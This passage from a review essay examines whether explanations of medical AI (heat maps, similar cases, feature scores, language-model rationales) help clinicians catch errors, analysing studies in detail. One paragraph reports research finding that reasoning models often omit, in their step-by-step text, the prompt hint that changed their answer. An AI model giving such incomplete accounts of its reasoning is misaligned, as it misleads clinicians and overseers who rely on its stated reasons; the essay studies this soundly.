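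A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. However, it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for a map to show.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these failures with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the hottest point fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time for one of those classifiers and 51% of the time for the best language-model maps. The language models they tested had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

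### Planting a shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave models a known fault and checked whether explanations exposed it. One task was to sort hand X-rays by stage of bone growth. They pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the images of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model on the altered set. They trained other models on images with a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

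To confirm the fault, they added the tag to images that a model had placed in other age groups. They counted a model as faulty if the tag moved more than 85% of those images to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that coloured only the tag, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. Four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty model, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for a sound model given the same tagged images. The maps coloured the tag even when the model did not use it, so a coloured tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The four methods did not include Grad-CAM.

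The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using various dog-breed classifiers. The table gives the median rating of the faulty classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
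| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less keen on a faulty model, but only one group rejected it. That group saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names in advance, so someone has to suspect the tag before they can test for it.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a program to tell explanations of faulty models from explanations of sound ones, then tested it on models it had not seen. On a set of simple drawn shapes, it was right for 72% to 83% of heat maps and 80% to 89% of sets of influential training images, where guessing would give 50%. But all 70 faulty models used to train the program had the same planted shortcut, so the training nearly specified which fault to look for.

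### Written rationales

A similar test works for text. A researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as a note that the referring doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. If it does, a faithful rationale should mention the cue.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using general-knowledge and science questions with hints in the prompt. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its step-by-step text 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did 39% of the time. A model can therefore write out a full argument and omit the hint that changed its answer. The percentages may not carry over to a current diagnostic assistant, because the questions were not clinical cases and newer models have replaced both of these.

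More information may be lost when the explanation is displayed. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out that users often see only a summary of the step-by-step text, sometimes written by a smaller model. They accept that generating the steps can make answers more accurate, but want developers to stop presenting the steps to users as reasons for the answer.

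LLaVA-RAD suggests how badly a rationale could mislead a radiologist. If a model gives the same answer with and without the X-ray, a sentence about an enlarged heart shadow cannot describe what led to the answer, even if the X-ray shows one. A radiologist who checked the X-ray would find the sentence true and trust the model more.

### The argument against explaining individual decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. Like Chanda and colleagues, they warned that people who see a coloured region tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. A clinician also has no way to check whether the explanation is right for a particular patient. They concluded that thorough validation,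 at the hospital that built the tool and at others, is a more direct way to make it safe. They accepted that explanations can help developers find faults in a model and describe how it behaves in general.

Ghassemi is also one of the many contributors to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which makes the broader claim that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would match the model, and people could simply read the model. This argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave out most of a calculation and still be right about the one thing it reports, for instance that covering the tag reverses the answer.

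Chapagai and colleagues tested on a large scale whether explanations reveal individual errors. They trained their two classifiers at one US hospital and ran them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it flagged were false alarms.

For each flag they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest:

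enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

A map with 90% of its heat in a region covering 60% of the image would score 1.5, and a map with evenly spread heat would score 1. If plausible maps go with correct answers, maps for correct flags should score higher than maps for false alarms. The table covers random pairs of one correct flag and one false alarm from the convolutional network. It shows how often the correct flag had the higher map score, and how often the model was more confident in it. Guessing would pick the correct flag 50% of the time.

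| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat on the chest | 48.4% | 48.7% | 61.8% |
| Model's confidence | 64.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

Adding the heat measure to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for this network. Concentrated heat was slightly more common among wrong flags at the training hospital but more common among correct ones in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital that treated it as a sign of error was wrong in Hanoi.

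This is a crude measure of plausibility. A radiologist could notice heat in the wrong part of the lung, which still counts as heat on the chest. But the convolutional network has a feature that limits what any reader could get from its maps. Its last step averages each feature map, multiplies the average by a weight and adds up the results. If *b* is a constant, the Grad-CAM values before the negative ones become zero satisfy:

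Σᵢⱼ heat(*i*, *j*) = *y* − *b*

The map spreads the score over the image. A false alarm with a high score has as much total heat as a true finding with the same score. A strongly coloured map therefore adds no support to the answer, and the reader can learn something new only from where the heat is.

### What developers find over many cases

The best-known success for explanations comes from an inherently interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a generalised additive model on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care.

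Doctors could spot the problem because the model had a single visible term for asthma that applied to every patient, and the developers could remove that term. The same pattern had shown up in a simpler model in the 1990s. The team decided at the time not to use a more accurate neural network because they could not see what similar patterns it had learned.

The case also shows that validation on old records can make a fault look like an improvement. Patients with asthma in the test records, like those in the training records, had received intensive care, so the asthma term would have made the model's predictions more accurate. A trial in which doctors acted on the score might have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk.

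Early developers of COVID-19 classifiers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such classifiers did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps helped to show why, and what developers needed to fix, by highlighting text markers and the edges of the film. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises the finding as classifiers learning how hospitals acquire their images rather than what the disease looks like.

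Reading maps one by one is slow, and *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to go through large sets of them to find a model's shortcut. Software can do some of the sorting. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a method called SpRAy, which groups the maps from many images by similarity. A cluster with heat in the top corner then stands out, and a developer needs to look at only a few examples. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applied related methods to four tasks, including ones with melanoma images and heart tracings.

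### Auditing a model and judging one patient

A developer who audits a model can combine weak evidence from many cases. Suppose a heat map highlights the hospital tag in 60% of tagged images if the model relies on the tag, and in 20% if it does not. A clinician who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model relies on the tag should raise her estimate to 25% after seeing one highlighted tag. A developer who checks 100 tagged images should see about 60 highlighted tags if the model relies on the tag and about 20 if it does not. Either count would rarely be off by more than ten by chance, so the developer can be almost certain whether the model relies on the tag.

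Examining more images does not help if the explanation method makes the same error every time. In the planted-tag experiment, maps coloured the tag even for models that did not use it, so a developer needs to know how often this happens. She can check the maps from a model that does not use the tag, or erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes. She also knows the correct diagnoses, so she can check whether errors cluster among untagged patients. A clinician usually cannot make these checks, because she has one image, no confirmed diagnosis and no way to run the model on an altered copy.

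A developer wants to know whether the model uses a shortcut, such as a tag in the image. If it does, the developer can remove the tag from the training images and retrain the model. A clinician wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and even being certain that the model used the tag would not tell her that. If the tag is correlated with disease at her hospital, the model might be right on 85% of tagged images. Rejecting every answer with a highlighted tag would then discard 85 correct answers for every 15 wrong ones.

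## What clinicians do with heat maps, similar cases and feature scores

If explanations help clinicians catch errors, a plainly absurd explanation should be the easiest to act on. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a randomised vignette study, in which clinicians judge written or imaged cases outside live care. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure.

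### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong thing

According to The Hospitalist, each clinician began with two patients and no AI, which gave a baseline. Six patients with AI followed, and the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, all the scores came from a standard model. For the other three, the researchers had biased the score for one disease. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists three planted biases, of which each clinician met only one:

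- **Pneumonia:** a high score for every patient aged 80 or over.
- **Heart failure:** a high score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- **COPD:** a high score for every X-ray to which the researchers had applied a certain image filter.

About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heat map for any score above 50.

The researchers produced the pneumonia bias by training a model to predict a patient's age and presenting its output as a pneumonia score. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the resulting heat maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The colour covers the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious. They expected participants to notice that the model was using the wrong part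 of the image and to stop relying on it.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the loss from biased advice by 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps could have made the loss slightly worse or recovered nearly two thirds of it. Heat maps are therefore unlikely to undo all the harm from a biased model, but they may undo a useful part of it. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, a trial would need about nine times as many clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

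The results also show no sign that heat maps made these clinicians more easily misled by the AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, the displays that helped more when the AI was right did more harm when it was wrong. Here, the estimates with heat maps were slightly better in both rows, though the 1.5-point advantage with the standard model is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures it comes from.

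The biased models mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This follows from the study's design, because all three biases raised a score and so could cause only false alarms. A model biased towards missing a disease would have given a low score, and clinicians would have seen no heat map.

The explanations were designed to make the AI's error visible, so the failure must have come later, but the trial did not record whether clinicians looked at the maps or how they interpreted them. Many may not have known what a strange map could mean. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The participants were also not radiologists, and specialists who read images all day might interpret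 the maps better.

A mammography experiment summarised by Ud Din and colleagues suggests that heat maps do not help radiologists catch AI errors. Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists in 2023. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers had drawn the explanations by hand, so a fault in a method such as Grad-CAM cannot account for the result.

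Part of the reason may be that bad advice does not make doctors look harder at the explanation, since they have little reason to do so unless they suspect the advice is wrong. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, also summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

More detail does not necessarily help either. In a breast-cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians saw AI advice with increasing amounts of explanation, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location to a map with confidence information. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the fuller explanations than with the simplest AI display. The clinicians also found the fuller explanations harder to understand, though they trusted the AI about as much.

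### Benefits with correct advice

Several studies have found that explanations improve diagnosis. In most of them, the improvement can't be attributed to clinicians catching errors, because of either the study's design or its published results.

In 2023, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, and in some cases marked the relevant area on the image. According to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, specialists in the task did not improve significantly, but physicians from other fields could benefit from the explanations. However, the study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed only correct advice, so a participant who accepted every suggestion without looking at the image would have got a perfect score.

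The annotations may still have reduced underreliance, which also harms patients. An emergency physician who doubts a correct report of a collapsed lung can look at the marked edge, see the collapse and accept the report. But the experiment cannot show what she would do if the mark were on a skin fold that looked like the edge of a lung.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. The researchers gave participants only correct AI advice to keep the pilot study short, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance.

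In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice came with either a local explanation, which marked the part of the patient's X-ray that supported the advice, much as a heat map does, or a global explanation, which showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, those figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

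Marking the image therefore helped only by getting physicians to accept correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw marked images did slightly worse, though the difference may be due to chance. Physicians also decided faster with these local explanations and followed the AI's advice more readily, whether or not it was right. Every participant saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the study cannot show whether either was better than the AI's answer alone. With either kind, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the AI was wrong.

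Chanda and colleagues' melanoma tool names the clinical features it detects and outlines where it found them. It has been tested with dermatologists twice. In the first test, published in 2024, 116 dermatologists diagnosed images without AI, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the answer and the explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from about 66% to 72% with the answer and to 73% with the explanation, but the second increase was not significant. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the tool both rose significantly when the explanation was added.

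The second test, in 2025, did find a benefit from explanations, which raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists reading 16 images by 2.8 percentage points compared with a standard AI system. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can add to accuracy, because the participants were specialists and the comparison was with AI advice rather than with no AI. Eye tracking also showed that the dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the tool, a sign of greater mental effort.

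Balanced accuracy, however, combines the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the tool was right on 81% of the images, close to its accuracy in earlier tests. An average gain of 2.8 points could then mean that the tool became more persuasive, with dermatologists doing 3.5 points better when it was right and no better when it was wrong. It could also mean that the tool became safer, with dermatologists doing about 15 points better when it was wrong and no better when it was right.

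### Similar cases and individual differences

Cabitza and colleagues showed similar past cases to 16 readers, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most. The reason Ud Din and colleagues favour is that similar cases might encourage a clinician to compare the alternatives, whereas a heat map only directs her attention. In another study they review, by Gallée and colleagues, six readers saw typical examples and lists of attributes with the AI's prediction. These explanations made them more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions.

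Nicolson and colleagues studied in more detail how clinicians respond to similar cases. They asked ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, so its explanations matched regions of the new image with regions of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known. Participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, which were at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in stage 1, saw the model's estimate in stage 2, and saw both the estimate and the explanation in stage 3.

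The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It was 14.3 days when the explanation was added, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.18 to 3.33 with the estimate and to 3.39 with the explanation, and both increases were statistically significant.

To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

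weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far a sonographer moved towards the model's estimate. If she first says 30 weeks, the model says 26 and she settles on 27, she has moved three of the four weeks, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. The average weight was 0.65 when sonographers saw the estimate alone and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, which was not a significant change.

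They also counted how often people relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. This happened on 65.8% of images without the explanation and 69.2% with it, again not a significant difference. The explanations made people slightly more confident without clearly changing how much they used the model or how well they chose when to use it. The growth in confidence may partly reflect practice, because stage 3 always came last.

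Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the explanations, six of the ten participants made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This participant stopped revealing the model's predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

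The participants were mistaken to lose interest in the model. Its average error on its own was only 9.4 days, and they would have done better by copying it. But they had reason to find its explanations odd, because sonographers usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus. Three participants wrote that the explanations were confusing or that they could not make sense of them, and one described the heat maps and boxes as often unrelated to the test image. An explanation that looks wrong can therefore lead a clinician to disregard accurate advice.

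Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The people who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved (a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and a hospital would learn who benefited only after giving them the tool.

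### Feature scores and acceptance

The evidence on feature scores comes mostly from decisions about treatment, so it bears on diagnosis only indirectly. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each vignette, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted it more with the clinical explanation than in either other form. Those who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with it also tended to accept more of its advice.

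A doctor given a list of SHAP scores has to work out what each number means for her patient. A clinical explanation includes that interpretation, so it is not surprising that she finds it more convincing. But acceptance, like any rate of agreement, counts wrong advice as well as right, so the increase may be a benefit or a harm.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also measured accuracy. The study's AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the ten most influential items from the patient's record. The scoring resembles SHAP's but also credits pairs of inputs that act together, such as a recent insulin dose and the blood sugar that followed it.

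Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| Condition | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from no AI to explained AI was significant, but the improvement from the AI dose alone to explained AI was not. In a separate test on ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but attached the explanation's scores to the wrong items. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change, and the benefit they had gained from the real explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the less experienced.

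This suggests that clinicians do read feature scores, since their responses changed when only the scores were changed. It is less clear what the result shows about error detection. The benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. If a doctor noticed that an explanation was nonsense and became less confident, her score would fall even if she still chose the right dose. Her doubt would then count as harm, although explanations are supposed to prompt such doubt. The test also paired bad explanations with the AI's usual doses, while the safety theory concerns explanations that expose bad advice.

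A further problem is that He and colleagues changed their explanations to fit medical knowledge without changing the dosing model. Specialists reviewed early versions of the explanations and objected to items that contradicted medical knowledge. The engineers turned those objections into constraints on the program that calculated the explanations. In one example, doctors had halved a patient's insulin before lunch and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for the model to recommend less insulin, which is medically backwards. With the constraint, the explanation counted it as a reason to recommend more.

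The original item may have been an error in the calculation. If it was accurate, the model was using the evidence the wrong way round, and the correction hid this fault from the doctors who needed to see it. In blinded ratings of 40 cases, the overlap between the ten items listed and those specialists considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The explanations became more plausible, but the ratings did not measure whether they became more faithful to the model.

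### Experience and expertise

Less experienced clinicians seem to gain more from explanations of good advice. In Gaube and colleagues' study, the non-specialists improved but the radiologists did not. In the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years' experience chose significantly better doses with explained AI advice, while senior clinicians changed little.

This is partly because an expert who would have given the right answer anyway gains little from a correct suggestion, however well the tool explains it. Novices have more room to improve but less knowledge to judge the explanation. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most from the real explanations and were the most vulnerable to the shuffled ones. Inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were also the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

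The pattern did not hold in Cabitza and colleagues' study, where specialists gained most from the similar cases. Clinicians may need expertise to judge which similarities between cases matter, whereas a mark on an X-ray can help someone who would not have known where to look. The difference could also be due to small samples. The insulin study had only four clinicians in each group, and its "senior" clinicians had at most about seven years' experience.

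Hospitals therefore face a difficult choice about whether to use explanations to support junior staff, who may benefit most when the tool is right but be least able to tell when it is wrong.

### What the counts of positive studies mean

The research overall looks encouraging at face value. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that directly measured how explanations of medical images affected clinical decisions. They classed the results of 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

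Such a count gives a study of six people the same weight as a study of 60 and ignores the size of the effect. The quality of the evidence is also poor. Of the 51 studies in the full review, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in only eight studies, moderate in 13 and high in 31. (These add up to 52, so they appear to have counted one study twice.) They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

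A more basic problem is the choice of comparison group. To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare AI advice that has an explanation with the same advice without one. Many studies compare explained AI with no AI, and Ud Din and colleagues accepted both kinds of study. Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy by five points and its heat map adds nothing. Studies that compare doctors using the AI and heat map with unaided doctors will tend to find a gain of about five points, and a reviewer may count each study as evidence that explanations help.

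Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect. But 5.2 of those six percentage points came with the prediction alone, and elsewhere in their review they note that the further 0.8 points with the heat map were not significant.

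The same calculation is possible for three of the studies described above.

| Study and measure | No AI | AI only | AI and explanation | Share of the total gain that came with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 13% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy with the standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 34% |
| Nicolson and colleagues, error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 15% |
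| He and colleagues, error in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 48% |

In the studies of neurosurgeons, sonographers and insulin dosing, the added gain from explanations was not statistically significant. Even that gain may be overstated, because participants in all three studies saw the explained version last and may have improved partly through practice. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning clinicians to see explanations or not.

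The neurosurgeons' small net gain also includes both corrections and new mistakes. When the heat map led them to change an answer, the change was wrong 31% of the time. If each change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, a net gain of 0.8 points implies that they changed only about 2% of their answers, or some 18 of 875. About 12 of those changes would have been corrections and about six new mistakes.

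The better studies support explanations less than the overall count does. Ud Din and colleagues summarize the eight low-risk studies but give diagnostic results for only three. Heat maps did not significantly improve the neurosurgeons' results, the clinicians in the breast-cancer study did worse with more explanation, and emergency physicians who saw heat maps during live work did not change their diagnoses. For the other five studies, the summaries mostly report how well people understood the explanations or how useful they found them. Those ratings are a poor substitute for diagnostic results, since one of the five studies found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

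Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and named clinical concepts are more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. The people who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians. Satisfaction with an explanation also does not show that a person can use it to catch a mistake.

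Three studies of prostate MRI suggest that explanations using named clinical concepts may help radiologists more than heat maps do. In the first, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly, mainly because the methods highlighted the wrong places. A companion study found that such methods did not help radiologists detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive tool that explained its output in clinical concepts, and their scoring improved. The studies also differed in design, however, so the type of explanation may not account for the difference.

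Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found a benefit, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to make clinicians deliberate, by showing either similar cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis.

One of the two negative results is hard to interpret. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as compliance on cases where the AI's answer was deliberately wrong, and in another as compliance with its predictions across all types of explanation. The first description would imply severe overreliance, but under the second, the figure could be quite reasonable, depending on how often the AI was right.

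## What clinicians do with written reasons from language models

A written rationale gives a doctor more to check than a heat map does. It contains claims, such as "the border is irregular", and connects them to a diagnosis, so she can look for a false claim or a weak step in the reasoning. But it may also lead her to accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have questioned.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

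*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written reasons. In the study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

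One group had no AI. The other three saw output from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, in one of these formats:

- **Standard output:** one diagnosis with little or no reasoning, in about 63 words.
- **Ranked list:** the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, in about 209 words.
- **Step-by-step rationale:** a chain of reasoning that ends in one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

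| Format | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the standard group (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

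The study's figures give that conclusion little support. GPT-4 is often more accurate when it has to reason step by step. Here it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, so the radiologists who saw the rationales also had better advice.

The published adherence rates show where the 7.2 points came from. Spitzer and colleagues report adherence separately for correct and incorrect explanations. The table below combines the two rates, weighting each by the number of cases inferred from the published percentages and group sizes.

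| | Standard output | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model got right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists followed the model when it was right | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Correct answers on those cases, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| Radiologists followed the model when it was wrong | 28.3% | 30.4% |

The 7.2-point rise in the third row accounts for the whole gain. About 4.4 points come from the extra case the model got right, and about 2.8 from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often. The cases the model got wrong contributed about the same share of correct answers in both groups. The step-by-step group had four such cases and the standard group had five, so the step-by-step group may have corrected a slightly larger fraction of them, but one easier case could explain that difference.

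Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they could read the reasoning. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the step-by-step output 30.4% of the time and the standard output 30.6%. There could still be a real effect in either direction, because four or five cases per group gave only 92 and 120 decisions. That leaves the difference uncertain by at least 12 percentage points either way.

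To correct a wrong diagnosis, radiologists must also give the right one. Spitzer and colleagues note that the model alone beat every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. If 73.9 points of that score came from cases the model got right, at most about six came from the fifth of cases it got wrong. The radiologists therefore rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses but gave the right diagnosis in no more than about 30% of the cases it got wrong.

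Clinicians do not seem to have judged the diagnosis by the reasoning, since flawed reasoning had little effect on whether they followed it. When the model's diagnosis was correct, the step-by-step group followed it 90.8% of the time with a correct explanation and 94.0% with a flawed one.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the model's accuracy in two ways. In one, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group remained significantly ahead. That supports a benefit from the format, but the adjusted result still averages over cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. A tendency to accept correct diagnoses would produce the same result, even if clinicians caught no more errors.

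They also separately analyzed the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the rationale, which had no significant advantage. The percentages imply that this subset was eight of the 20 cases. Accuracy with AI was so high that the model was probably right on all or nearly all of them, so this comparison cannot show much about catching errors either.

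Dropout is another reason for caution. Of 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If those who dropped out differed between formats, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience and skills, the advantage over the standard output was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Ranked lists

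Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list when the advice was wrong. They followed an incorrect diagnosis 80.0% of the time when the explanation was also wrong, and 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct.

This is surprising, because doctors learn to list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers choose among them and stop thinking about others. They cite research from the 1970s in which people who saw a diagram of possible causes underestimated how much it left out. In this set of cases, four of the 20 lists omitted the correct diagnosis.

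A single line of reasoning may make it easier for radiologists to think of alternatives. But the standard output also named a single diagnosis, and radiologists followed it about as rarely when it was wrong. The difference could therefore come from the number of diagnoses shown, not the reasoning.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

In their second skin experiment, Xu and colleagues found that primary care physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. The 153 physicians, with an average of six years in practice, each looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Most photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a harmless rash called pityriasis rosea, or a skin lymphoma. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12. The experiment used the same four displays as the one with 623 lay people.

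Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the basic output and 17.7 with the written rationale, though the difference could be due to chance. Digital Health Insights repeats the 17.7 figure in its report on the *Nature Medicine* version, and Columbia DBMI repeats the main results for lay people. The more detailed numbers here come from the preprint.

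The rationale that had made lay people more deferential had no clear effect on physicians' behavior. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. Lay people use the same explanations to form an opinion.

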